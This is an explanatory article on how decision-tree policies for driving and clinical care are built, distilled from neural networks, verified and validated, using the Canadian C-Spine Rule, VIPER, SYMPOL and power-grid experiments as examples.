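# Validating decision-tree policies for driving and clinical care

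## Decision-tree policies and the procedures people follow

A decision-tree policy chooses an action through a short series of questions, with each answer leading to another question or to the action. Many hospital treatment flowcharts have this form. Machine-learning researchers also train trees to control simulated vehicles and robots, partly because people can read them and partly because computers can often check them by exact methods. A readable policy can still be bad, so doctors, engineers and regulators need other evidence before they rely on it. That evidence comes from mathematical proof, simulation, past records, trials, and monitoring once the policy is in use.

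### The parts of a tree policy

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state the decision-maker can be in. The state is the set of measured facts the policy uses, such as speed and gap, or blood pressure and drug dose. The policy can be written as a function π that takes a state s and returns an action a = π(s). The action depends only on the state, so two patients with the same measurements get the same treatment, even if they arrived at those measurements in different ways. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses the standard model for such problems, the Markov decision process, in which the action at each step also depends only on the current state.

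A decision tree is one way to write down a policy. An inner node holds a question and has a branch for each answer. A leaf, at the end of a branch, holds an action. The user starts at the top node, the root, and follows the answers down to a leaf. The depth of the tree is the number of questions on its longest path.

In many trees that machines run, each question compares a single measurement with a fixed number, so the leaves divide the space of possible states into boxes, with one action per box. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026), a method for checking and repairing tree policies, uses this structure to carry a whole box of states through the calculation at once, where a simulation would have to try states one at a time.

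### A tree for one decision: the Canadian C-Spine Rule

Emergency doctors use the Canadian C-Spine Rule to decide whether an alert patient with a blow to the head or neck needs imaging of the cervical spine, the part of the backbone in the neck. It is a clinical decision rule, meaning a short, tested set of findings that guides a diagnosis or treatment. Stiell, Wells and colleagues (2001), in *The Canadian C-Spine Rule for Radiography in Alert and Stable Trauma Patients*, derived it from examinations of 8,924 adults. It has three questions:

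1. Does the patient have any high-risk factor? These are an age of 65 or more, a dangerous mechanism of injury (a dive or a high-speed crash, for example), and tingling or numbness in the arms or legs. If yes, image the neck.
2. Does the patient have any low-risk factor, which makes it safe to test how far the neck moves? These are a simple rear-end car collision, a sitting position in the emergency department, having walked at any time since the injury, neck pain that began only after a delay, and no tenderness along the midline of the neck. If no, image the neck.
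3. Can the patient turn the neck 45 degrees to the left and to the right? If no, image the neck. If yes, the patient needs no imaging.

A 40-year-old driver has a stiff neck after a simple rear-end collision, but she has no tingling and walked to the ambulance. The answers to the first two questions are no and yes. She can turn her head both ways, so the third answer is yes and she doesn't get imaging. Her passenger goes for imaging after the first question because he is 70, and he is never asked to turn his head.

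The order of the questions matters here because answering the last one means moving a neck that may be broken. When a computer reads a number from a sensor, the reading changes nothing, so a programmer can often reorder the questions freely. *Spinal injury* (2016), a guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, repeats the rule and warns that the neck-movement test is safe only in people who have a low-risk factor and no high-risk factor.

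The size of a tree depends on what counts as one question. As drawn above, the tree has three inner nodes, four leaves and a depth of three, but two of its questions combine several findings. If each node tests only one finding, the tree has 13 inner nodes, 14 leaves and a depth of nine, and the neck-turning question appears at the end of five separate branches.

The rule also covers only some patients. *Canadian C-Spine Rule study for alert and stable trauma patients* (Stiell, Wells and colleagues, 2002) defines "alert" as a score of 15, the maximum, on the Glasgow Coma Scale of consciousness, and "stable" as a systolic blood pressure above 90 mm Hg and 10 to 24 breaths a minute. The study excluded patients under 16, pregnant women, and people with stab or gunshot wounds, acute paralysis or known disease of the vertebrae. The rule has no leaf for these people, so its users need to check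 whether it applies to a patient before they reach the root question. NICE extends the rule to children, but cautions that it is difficult to apply to them.

### A tree that runs again and again

A doctor normally goes through the C-Spine Rule once for each patient. A tree that controls a car has to give an action many times in a single journey, and each action changes the situation in which the next decision falls. The following driving tree is an invention for the purpose of illustration, and nobody should put it in a car:

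- If the gap to the vehicle ahead is at most 10 m, brake at 6 m/s².
- Otherwise, if the gap is at most 30 m, slow at 1 m/s².
- Otherwise, keep speed.

The tree has two inner nodes, three leaves and a depth of two. With a gap of 25 m, the answer to the first question is no and the second is yes, so the car slows gently. The tree does not use speed, so a car at 5 m/s and a car at 35 m/s get the same action at the same gap.

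In a closed loop, each action changes the state, and the policy then decides again. If f describes how the surroundings respond, the next state is f(s, π(s)), and applying the same formula to that state gives the one after it. In *Safety verification of decision-tree policies in continuous time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) add the control period, the time between readings of the state, as a third element alongside the tree and the surroundings.

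Suppose the car runs the invented tree once per second and holds each action until the next decision. It is following a vehicle travelling at a steady 15 m/s (54 km/h).

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Own speed (m/s) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0 | 17 | keep speed |
| 1 | 29.0 | 17 | slow |
| 2 | 27.5 | 16 | slow |
| 3 | 27.0 | 15 | slow |
| 4 | 27.5 | 14 | slow |
| 5 | 29.0 | 13 | slow |
| 6 | 31.5 | 12 | keep speed |

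By the third second the car has matched the speed of the vehicle ahead, but it keeps slowing because the gap is still under 30 m. From the sixth second it travels at 12 m/s and falls another 3 m behind every second, indefinitely, because no leaf contains an instruction to speed up. Each decision looks sensible on its own. The outcome is much worse when the car approaches stationary traffic at high speed, because it starts braking hard only at 10 m.

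Researchers study real trees of about this size. Schilling and colleagues show one that balances a pole on a moving cart, a standard test problem in control. The tree runs every 0.02 seconds. If the pole's angle is at most −0.014, the tree pushes the cart in one direction. Otherwise, it pushes the cart the same way if the pole's rate of turning is at most −0.201, and the opposite way if not.

Any claim about a closed loop needs a horizon, the number of steps or length of time over which the claim holds. Schilling and colleagues compute which states the cart and pole can reach within 100 steps, or two seconds. König and colleagues set a horizon of 200 steps for the same task and call a policy safe if, from every permitted starting state, every state up to step 200 stays inside a safe set. They could not prove this for any of the trees they tested that had near-maximal scores in ordinary trials.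 For one of these trees, the proof reached only 27 steps. Their method can fail to prove that a safe policy is safe, so these figures are lower limits. A drug-dosing tree that a nurse consults every morning is also part of a closed loop, with a control period of one day and perhaps a horizon of one hospital stay.

### Procedures that depend on earlier steps

Many flowcharts are procedures rather than policies in this strict sense. A procedure is an ordered set of steps and branches, and the right next step may depend on what has already happened. NICE gives one for immobilising an adult's spine: hold the head in line, fit a collar unless the patient has a compromised airway or a known spinal deformity, reassess the airway, move the patient onto a scoop stretcher, then secure the head with blocks and tape. The airway check after the collar is a separate step from any earlier check, but a rule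 whose state contained only the condition of the airway could not distinguish them.

Waiting times have the same effect. A person can follow the instruction "Repeat the blood test after six hours" only if they know when the last test took place. Robotics engineers and game developers often write procedures as behaviour trees, which are not decision trees despite the name. Their nodes include tasks such as "open the gripper". Each task returns success, failure or still running, and that result determines what runs next. Some behaviour trees also keep a record of finished tasks.

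A standard way to turn a procedure back into a policy is to add the missing facts to the state, such as the minutes since the last dose or the number of attempts so far. Methods for checking policies then apply again, but there are more states to check. A timer with 60 possible values and a counter with four multiply the number of states by 240. Someone also has to record the added facts, which on a ward may mean keeping a note that staff pass on at each change of shift.

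Tree search is different from a decision tree. At each turn, a chess program that uses tree search builds a new tree of possible moves and replies and compares where they lead, so its nodes are situations that might arise. The nodes of a decision tree are questions about the present, and the designers fix them before anyone uses the tree.

### Who acts on the tree

The same tree can be used in three ways. In the simplest, a machine acts on the output directly, as in the cart-and-pole task, so no person can catch a wrong leaf before it takes effect. If a sensor measures a gap of 9.8 m as 10.4 m, the hypothetical driving tree takes the wrong branch and brakes far too weakly. A test therefore has to include the sensors, timing, brakes and surroundings as well as the tree.

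In medicine, a decision tree's output is more often advice to a person, who then decides what to do. For example, a clinician using the C-Spine Rule on MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, enters the findings and reads the recommendation before making a decision. Guidelines are also advisory, and NICE states that its recommendations are not mandatory. A tree's accuracy alone doesn't determine its effect on patients, because clinicians may ignore good advice or catch an error in bad advice. Validation should therefore compare care with and without the advice.

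People also carry out the steps themselves, from memory or from paper. NHS Scotland provides the C-Spine Rule as a flowchart for this purpose. To make the rule easy to use this way, its developers, Stiell and colleagues, planned to round cut-offs to memorable numbers (a best cut-off of 63.7 years would become 65) and to present the rule in a form that needs no computation. Even so, physicians in a later study skipped the neck-turning step in 845 of 8,283 patients (recounted in Stiell, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2007, *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol*), and paramedics misapplied the rule in 16.4% of cases (Vaillancourt, Charette and colleagues, 2011, *Evaluation of the safety of C-spine clearance by paramedics*). When people carry out the steps, validation also needs to test how they interpret the questions.

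Clinicians use versions of the Canadian C-Spine Rule that differ from one another. The Scottish flowchart counts a patient as able to turn the neck "regardless of pain". NICE recommends imaging for patients with a low-risk factor who cannot turn the neck, and advises against it for those who can and are also pain free. Neither recommendation covers a patient with a low-risk factor, no high-risk factor and a sore neck who can still turn it fully, unless something suggests an injury lower down the spine. An audit at two district hospitals, *Does applying the Canadian Cervical Spine rule reduce cervical spine radiography rates*, gives the high-risk age as over 65, which moves patients who are exactly 65 to a different branch. A form for paramedics headed *The Canadian C-Spine Rule* deliberately replaces imaging with "immobilisation" at its leaves and lists four low-risk factors instead of five.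 Evidence about one version supports another only as far as such differences do not matter, which someone has to check.

### Verification, validation and certification

Verification means showing, by proof or by test, that a policy meets a stated specification. For an online version of the C-Spine Rule, the specification could be that the program always returns the same answer as the published rule. The rule depends on nine yes-or-no findings (three high-risk factors, five low-risk factors and the neck test), so a tester can try all 2⁹ = 512 combinations. For the driving tree, a specification might require the gap to stay above 2 m for 60 seconds from a given set of starting gaps and speeds.

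Validation means showing that the policy, used as intended, does what its users and its patients or other road users need. A policy can match the published rule on all 512 answers and still send patients with fractures home without a scan, because the rule itself might miss them. A car that never moves would meet many specifications about collisions without meeting its passengers' needs. Clinical researchers often use "validation" more narrowly, to mean testing a fixed rule on new patients. We call that test external validation, and it supplies only part of what validation in the broader sense requires.

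Certification, which some laws call approval, is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product meets set requirements. The body normally looks at evidence of both other kinds. Its decision applies to a particular product for a particular use, so it does not cover the same tree in another vehicle or clinic.

### What a run without failures proves

Much of the evidence on tree policies is that no failures occurred in a given number of trials. That number gives an upper bound on the true failure rate. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would make a run without failures even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n.

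Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this formula whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero, and advised using it for n above 30. With n = 150, the bound is 3/150, or 2% (the exact value is 1.98%). With n = 10,000, it is 0.03%, so a policy with no failures in 10,000 trials could still fail 300 times in a million uses without exceeding the bound.

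Deciding what counts as a trial is the hard part. Only patients with an important neck injury can show whether the C-Spine Rule misses such injuries. The derivation study had 151 of them among its 8,924 patients, so n is 151, and the bound of 2% agrees with the range of 98% to 100% that Stiell and colleagues gave for the share of injuries the rule detects. In a closed loop, each decision depends on the one before, so the 10,000 decisions that the cart-and-pole tree makes in a 200-second run count as one trial in the formula.

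## How tree policies are written, learned and copied from neural networks

Experts can write a tree policy by hand, or an algorithm can learn one from labelled examples, by imitating a neural network, or by searching for the tree that scores best in a simulator. These methods tend to produce different errors, so anyone who validates a tree needs to know how it was made.

### Steps written by experts

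Clinicians and engineers often choose a tree's questions and actions themselves, as in NICE's steps for immobilising a spine. An expert can include a rare emergency even if it doesn't appear in any records. The weak points of these trees are their numbers and the situations nobody thought of.

One threshold in the invented driving tree is wrong. A car at speed v that brakes at b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. With b = 6 m/s² and 10 m of road, it can stop behind a stationary vehicle only from speeds up to √(2 × 6 × 10), about 11 m/s or 39 km/h. The car may also wait up to a second before its next decision, which lowers that limit further. Algebra is enough to find this error, but there is no such formula for a blood pressure threshold, so checking one requires evidence from patients.

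Experts can also fix a tree's structure and let a learning algorithm fill in the rest, as Demirović, Schilling and Lukina (2024) mention in *In Search of Trees*. The developers of the C-Spine Rule instead planned to start from patient data and then round the resulting cut-offs. Rounding changes the action for some patients, so test results for the unrounded rule do not automatically apply to the rounded one.

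### Trees grown from labelled examples

If someone has already recorded states and the right action for each, an algorithm can choose the questions. The standard one is CART, short for "classification and regression trees", which Leo Breiman and three colleagues published as a book in 1984. Suppose a driver's log contains these six moments:

| Moment | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Driver's action |
|---|---|---|---|
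| A | 8 | 11 | brake |
| B | 20 | 9 | keep speed |
| C | 26 | 25 | brake |
| D | 34 | 15 | keep speed |
| E | 42 | 28 | keep speed |
| F | 50 | 20 | keep speed |

CART looks for the question that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. A common measure of mixture is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of the group with action k. A group with only one action has an impurity of 0, and an even mix of two actions has 0.5. Ringer and Tokic (2026) use this measure in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*.

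1. The full group has two "brake" and four "keep speed" labels, so its impurity is 1 − (1/3)² − (2/3)² = 0.444.
2. CART tries a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbouring values, which gives five questions about the gap and five about speed. For each question it averages the impurity of the two groups, weighted by their size. "Is the gap at most 14 m?" separates A from the rest and scores 0.267. "Is the gap at most 30 m?" puts A, B and C on one side and three "keep speed" moments on the other. It scores 0.222, the lowest of the ten, and becomes the root.
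3. D, E and F all have the same action, so they form a leaf. CART repeats the procedure on A, B and C, where "Is the speed at most 10 m/s?" separates B from the other two and brings the impurity to 0.

The finished tree brakes only if the gap is 30 m or less and the car is going faster than 10 m/s. Otherwise, it keeps speed. It reproduces all six labels in the training data. It also keeps speed at 9 m/s with a gap of 2 m, because the log has no slow car that close to another vehicle. Engineers therefore can't use the tree's perfect agreement with the training data to judge its decisions in such a state.

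CART never revises an earlier question, so it can miss a smaller tree that starts with a less promising one. It also treats each moment as a separate example and ignores where an action leads. The labels may be poor, since they record what the driver did, whether or not it was wise. Validation therefore has to cover label quality, states missing from the data, and the tree's behaviour in a closed loop. Trees grown from patients' outcomes have a further problem, because the records may omit doctors' reasons for choosing the treatments.

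### Copying a neural policy

Labels are scarce when people have to supply them, but a neural network can label as many states as needed. The network computes its action using thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Researchers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which a computer tries actions in a simulator and adjusts these numbers to raise a score called the reward. They can then distil the network, known as the teacher, into a tree.

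The obvious method is to run the teacher, record its states and actions, and give them to CART. But the tree will sometimes act differently from the teacher, and in a closed loop this leads to states that the teacher never visited. A teacher that always stays in the middle of the lane supplies no examples of how to get back from the edge. DAGGER, an algorithm from 2011, deals with this by collecting states from the learner's own runs. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, kept that idea, added weights for the cost of mistakes, and called the result VIPER:

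1. Run the current tree several times and record every state it visits. In the first round there is no tree yet, so use the teacher's own runs.
2. Label each state with the action that the teacher would take there.
3. Add these examples to the ones from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set at random from the whole collection, with the chance of drawing a state proportional to how much a wrong action there could cost.
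5. Fit a new tree to this training set with CART, and go back to step 1.

After a set number of rounds, VIPER returns the tree that performs best in a further check. For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 runs each.

Step 4 weights each state using two quantities. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the teacher from then on, and V(s) is the expected total from following the teacher throughout. The weight of a state is V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), the difference in expected reward between the teacher's choice and the worst action available. Suppose that a second of needless braking on an empty road loses one point, while a second of keeping speed just behind a stopped lorry loses 100. If those are the worst actions in each state, VIPER draws the second state 100 times as often, so it has more influence on the tree that CART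 fits.

Bastani and colleagues use a small example to explain why this beats counting disagreements. With numbers filled in, the example is a corridor of 19 squares, and the run starts in the middle. The square at the right end has a reward of 29.5. One square before the left end, a passage leads down to a reward of 30, and the left end has none. The teacher goes left for eight squares and then down.

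Suppose that the only available copies are "always go left" and "always go right". Each makes ten decisions before its run ends. "Always go left" differs from the teacher in one of them, at the entrance to the passage, and earns nothing. "Always go right" differs in nine and earns 29.5. Choosing the copy with fewer disagreements therefore loses all 30 points, while choosing the one that gives up fewer points loses only half a point. The example measures the points lost through the action each policy actually takes. VIPER's weight is cruder because it assumes the worst action, so it can also be high in states where only an absurd choice would do harm.

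There is also a theoretical argument for weighting errors by the reward they lose. If the copy is accurate in the critical states, the bound on its total lost reward grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the earlier bound for counting disagreements can grow with the square of that number. However, the proof requires convexity, a mathematical property that decision-tree training lacks, so the bound does not apply to the trees VIPER produces, and Bastani and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic.

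### Whether people can read trees of this size

The weighting had a large effect on tree size. In Atari Pong, with measurements of the ball and paddle as the state, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, compared with 7,967 for DAGGER. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER needed 3,459. The policy for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, was much harder to compress. The tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

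The 769-node Pong tree has 384 questions and 385 leaves. An engineer who took 30 seconds to check each leaf and the path to it would need a little over three hours. The half-cheetah tree, with 4,879 leaves, would take about 40 hours, and few people would remember the first leaves by the end. Tracing a single decision is far easier. The Pong trees had at most 16 levels, so an investigator could explain any one move with 16 answers or fewer.

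Such trees seem traceable but not readable. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because computers can check them efficiently. For a computer, 769 nodes are few, and it took under three seconds to calculate how far a given Pong state could shift before the tree's action changed.

There is less evidence from studies with people. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a study of 231 online participants, who predicted a policy's actions more accurately from a tree than from a text description but preferred using the text. The study compared formats, so it provides little evidence about how large a tree can grow before this advantage disappears. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that researchers have no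 agreed definition of an interpretable policy, so claims about interpretability depend on the measure they choose.

Ringer and Tokic tried to shrink distilled trees after training. They measured size by counting leaves, but conceded that a larger tree with familiar measurements may be easier to read than a small one with obscure ones. Their main method removes the nodes that the policy visits least, reruns the policy, and keeps the change only if the reward has not fallen too far. On a simulated moon landing, it cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while the average score fell from about 237 to 206. The score did not fall steadily as the tree shrank, and an intermediate tree with 116 leaves scored only 138. Scores also varied widely from run to run, so small differences in score between the trees mean little.

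This kind of pruning is risky in driving and clinical care because it can remove branches for rare emergencies, such as a child running into the road. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, so they rerun the policy after each cut. But if the emergency does not occur in those runs, or occurs once in thousands, removing its branch will barely change the average reward. A pruned tree therefore needs its own tests on rare, dangerous states, even if the larger tree passed them.

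### Fidelity and its limits

Researchers usually report how well a tree copies its teacher as fidelity, the share of test states in which both choose the same action. Farooq and Iqbal (2026) reached 97.9% for networks that steer groups of simulated drones in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. Fidelity was only 78.2% with the drones' raw observations, and the researchers raised it by designing 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target. At a depth of 15, each drone's tree still had about 3,600 nodes.

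The model of the drones' task runs for up to 200 steps, so at 97.9% fidelity a drone would choose a different action from its teacher about four times in a full run. A harmless detour lowers fidelity as much as a turn towards another drone.

Fidelity also depends on which states are used to train and test the tree. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2025) fitted their trees for the game Ms. Pac-Man to just 36 states, placed at the boundaries between the teacher's actions. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) presented a later version of the method in *ReShap*. They switched to every state the teacher had visited in 1,000 games, so that the tree would reflect how the teacher behaves.

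Even perfect fidelity shows only that the tree matches the network it copies. One of the networks in *ReShap* chose the same action throughout its recorded games of Ms. Pac-Man, so a tree with a single leaf and no questions would copy it with 100% fidelity.

Researchers therefore also need to run the tree in a closed loop. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) separately measures how closely the tree's commands match the teacher's and how often the tree maintains balance for 1,000 steps.

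### A distilled tree on a simulated power grid

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, test imitation on a demanding task: controlling a simulated power grid with 14 substations and 20 transmission lines. When a line is close to overheating, the controller can choose from 219 actions to relieve it, each of which switches equipment between connection points in a substation.

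Researchers trained a neural network as the teacher, then collected states in which at least one power line carried more than 85% of its limit. For each state, they sampled three actions as labels from the teacher's probabilities. They then fitted a tree with 100 leaves, 199 nodes and a depth of 18. The tree chose the teacher's top-ranked action in 78.3% of test states and one of the teacher's top three in 99.9%.

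The first of these figures is less impressive than it looks because one leaf, which always gives the same switching action, covers 89.6% of the samples. If the test states are similar, the other leaves can account for at most 10.4 percentage points of the agreement. A rule that always gave this one action would therefore match the teacher in roughly 68% of states or more.

The tree did better than its teacher in the closed loop. Dmitruka and Freivalds ran each controller in 100 new episodes of up to three weeks of simulated time. They also tested a random forest that combined the outputs of 100 larger trees.

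| Controller | Matches the teacher's top action | Episodes that lasted three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No action | – | 3 |
| Neural network (teacher) | – | 37 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 59 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 59 |

The forest agreed with the teacher much less often than the tree did but survived just as long, so fidelity was a poor guide to performance here. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest several reasons why the copies outperformed the teacher. The teacher was only partly trained and still took some actions at random, whereas the tree always gives the same action in the same state. The training data also concentrated on the stressed states in which decisions matter. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and a better-trained teacher might have outperformed the copies.

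The tree still failed before the end in 41 episodes. In one episode it completed, it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so the table counts this episode as a success, and the overload is visible only in a plot of the line loads.

The network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on how the substations were connected. Grid operators may find the tree easier to follow, since they think about switching in terms of connections. But two policies that agree while connections and loads vary together may disagree when the same connections occur with unusual loads. Dmitruka and Freivalds identify this risk, and they tested only one small grid.

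They call the tree a candidate controller and do not regard it as certified for safety. They write that a real deployment would need hard limits on the tree's actions, checks on what would happen if equipment failed, a way to detect uncertainty, and a fallback to cautious operation in unfamiliar conditions. Each guard would sometimes overrule the tree and change the closed loop, so engineers would have to repeat the tests with the guards in place.

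### Training the hard tree itself

Distillation often loses performance because researchers train one policy for reward and then use a tree that copies it. Ringer and Tokic's half-cheetah tree, which could have up to 1,024 leaves, scored 5,023, while its teacher scored 8,898. The obvious remedy is to train the tree directly for reward, but the usual method for training neural networks requires that a small change in a parameter cause a small change in the output. In an ordinary "hard" tree, moving a threshold from 30 m to 30.1 m leaves the action unchanged in most states and switches it to a different one in a few.

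Some researchers get round this with a soft tree, which sends each state down both branches with different weights. At a gap of 29 m, a soft version of the driving tree might give 55% of the weight to slowing at 1 m/s² and 45% to keeping speed, and so slow the car at 0.55 m/s². A soft tree's nodes can also mix several measurements, which makes the tree hard to read. After training, the researchers convert it into a hard tree with one measurement and one threshold per node. The car must then either slow at the full 1 m/s² or keep speed, and the researchers did not test that behaviour during training.

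In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) measured how much information loss harms tree policies on several tasks. In one task, the policy has to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Trained policy | Its score | Score of the hard tree made from it |
|---|---|---|
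| Neural network, copied into a tree of depth 8 | −191 | −854 |
| Soft tree, converted to a hard one | −310 | −1,343 |
| SYMPOL | −323 | −323 |

SYMPOL, their own method, trains the hard tree itself, so it has no conversion step. For example, if the tree tests whether the gap is at least 30 m and the gap is 29 m, SYMPOL puts the difference of −1 into a smooth S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which gives 0.27, and rounds this to 0, meaning "no". The policy therefore always acts as a hard tree. To calculate how to adjust the threshold, SYMPOL uses a straight-through operator, which leaves out the rounding and takes the slope of the smooth curve, about 0.2 at this point. The true slope of the rounded function is zero almost everywhere, so the smooth curve's slope is used instead to give the training a usable direction.

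A change near the root of a tree can redirect many states at once, so training a tree is less stable than training a neural network. Marton and colleagues therefore collect more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount. After they removed redundant branches, the trees averaged 50.5 nodes, small enough for a person to read in one sitting.

SYMPOL avoids the loss from conversion, but a small tree may still be too simple for the task. On a simulated moon landing, SYMPOL scored −57, the best of the other hard trees scored −150, and a neural network scored 241. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, also train trees directly for reward, using a different algorithm. Their trees performed about as well as ones extracted from networks, but training needed large batches of data and could get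 stuck on a tree that small changes cannot improve, even though a better one exists.

Direct training also does not ensure that the reward represents the right goal. Marton and colleagues trained a tree to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding lava, and it succeeded every time. When they read the tree, they found that it had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, which was enough because the goal was always in the same corner. The policy got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. Networks trained on the same task failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted this by reading them. A tree trained with random positions solved the altered task.

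### Searching for small trees

When trees are very small, a computer can go through all the candidates. Demirović and colleagues do this for black-box systems, where the computer can run a simulator but cannot see its equations. The user chooses a list of permitted thresholds, a maximum tree size and a set of starting states. The algorithm then runs each tree in the simulator, in order of size, and keeps the best. If there are several starting states, it judges each tree by its worst run.

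The number of possible trees grows very quickly with the number of questions. For a fixed shape with n questions, each chosen from P candidates, and A possible actions at each leaf, there are up to Pⁿ × Aⁿ⁺¹ trees. Four measurements with 20 thresholds each give P = 80, so three questions and two actions allow up to 80³ × 2⁴, or about 8.2 million, trees.

The algorithm skips trees that would behave exactly like one it has already run. Suppose it has tested a driving tree with the question "Is the gap at least 10 m?", and the smallest gap that got the answer "yes" was 23 m. Any threshold between 10 m and 23 m would have given the same answers at every step, and so the same run. The next threshold worth testing is therefore the first one above 23 m. On the cart-and-pole task, with trees of depth two and one starting state, this cut the number of trees to run from 2.2 million to 49,000 without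 risk of missing the best one.

Unlike imitation or training for reward, an exhaustive search can show that no tree of the chosen size solves the task. But the search slows quickly as thresholds are added. For the pendulum, with trees of depth three, going from 5 to 20 thresholds per measurement raised the average running time from about 7 seconds to 366. The guarantee also covers only the listed thresholds and starting states, and it holds only if the same action in the same state always has the same result. That condition can fail in clinical care, where two patients with the same blood pressure can respond differently to the same dose.

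The method in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) allows for chance but needs a complete model with the probability of every outcome. Starting from a tree for a model with 1.5 million states, it found one 90% smaller that lost only 1% of the best possible performance. Both kinds of search find the best tree for a simulator or a model. If the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, the search may well choose a tree that brakes too late, because braking late carries no penalty in the simulator.

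## What reading and analysing the tree can establish

An engineer can check from the tree alone whether a policy gives an action in every state, whether it ever gives a forbidden one, and how large a measurement error must be to change the action. These checks are exact and usually quick because they concern one decision at a time and need no model of how the car or the patient responds. For the same reason, they can't show that the action leads to a good outcome.

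### From paths to rules

Each path from the root to a leaf is an if-then rule. The answers along the path, joined by "and", are its conditions, and the action at the leaf is its conclusion. The invented driving tree has three leaves and therefore three rules:

- If the gap is at most 10 m, brake at 6 m/s².
- If the gap is above 10 m and at most 30 m, slow at 1 m/s².
- If the gap is above 30 m, keep speed.

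In *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani check trees one path at a time. For the driving tree, this would mean checking only three cases.

Larger trees often test the same measurement several times on one path. For example, the conditions "gap at most 30 m, speed above 10 m/s, gap at most 20 m, gap above 5 m" reduce to a gap between 5 and 20 m and a speed above 10 m/s, since only the tightest limits matter.

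Other redundant conditions are harder to see. In the version of the C-Spine Rule that tests one finding per node, a patient reaches the leaf "image the neck" after nine answers if she has no high-risk factor, has only the last of the five low-risk factors, and can't turn her neck. Eight of those answers make no difference, because anyone who can't turn the neck ends at an imaging leaf. A doctor who takes the path as an explanation might think the absence of tingling counted towards the scan, but a patient with tingling would have been scanned too.

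A program can find unnecessary conditions in a rule by removing one and looking for a leaf with a different action that fits the remaining conditions. If there is no such leaf, the condition was unnecessary, and the program tries the next. The doctor still has to go through the earlier questions because they establish whether it is safe to test the neck.

### Whether every case gets exactly one action

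When a computer runs a tree on complete measurements, it always reaches exactly one leaf, but missing measurements can lead to the wrong one. Many programming languages represent a failed reading as a special value, "not a number", and treat any "at most" comparison with it as false. The answer to both questions in the driving tree would then be no, and a car with a dead sensor would keep its speed. Testers should treat "no reading" as a separate case and give it an action.

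Rules written as separate sentences can contradict each other or leave gaps. NICE's two recommendations, for example, leave out the patient who has a sore neck but can still turn it. A program can check a list of rules by looking for a state that satisfies two rules with different actions, and then for a state that satisfies none. If each rule only sets limits on single measurements, two rules overlap exactly when their ranges overlap for every measurement. "Slow if the gap is under 30 m" and "keep speed if the gap is over 30 m" do not overlap, but neither covers a gap of exactly 30 m. *Improving medical protocols by formal methods* (ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues, 2006) describes a tool called Commander that looks for such omissions. Its developers used it on a guideline for childhood immunisation and found several missing rules.

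A leaf is unreachable if the conditions on its path contradict each other. CART does not produce such leaves, because each of its questions has training examples on both sides, but people can create them by editing a tree. If an engineer mistypes the first threshold of the driving tree as 40 m, the car never slows gently, because the gap would have to be both above 40 m and at most 30 m. The unreachable leaf is harmless in itself, but it points to the typing error, which makes the car brake hard at 40 m.

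### Whether any path breaks a stated rule

The same method can check a tree against a drug contraindication, a condition in which patients should not receive the drug. Here is another invented tree, for high blood pressure, which nobody should use on patients:

- If the systolic pressure is below 140 mm Hg, give no drug.
- Otherwise, if the patient is 55 or older, give a calcium-channel blocker.
- Otherwise, give an ACE inhibitor.

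ACE inhibitors can harm a fetus, so the safety rule is that no pregnant patient gets one. The checker takes every path that ends in an ACE inhibitor, adds the condition "the patient is pregnant", and searches for a patient who meets all the conditions on the path. A pregnant 30-year-old with a blood pressure of 150 meets them, so she is a counterexample, a specific state in which the policy breaks its specification.

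Changing the thresholds would not reliably fix this, because the tree has no question about pregnancy. The designers could add one just before the ACE inhibitor and send pregnant patients to a specialist. The path to the drug would then contain "not pregnant", which contradicts the condition that the checker adds, so the tree would follow the rule for every possible patient. However, the proof relies on the patient's record, which may be wrong if she does not yet know that she is pregnant. The proof also covers only this contraindication, and someone has to write down the others.

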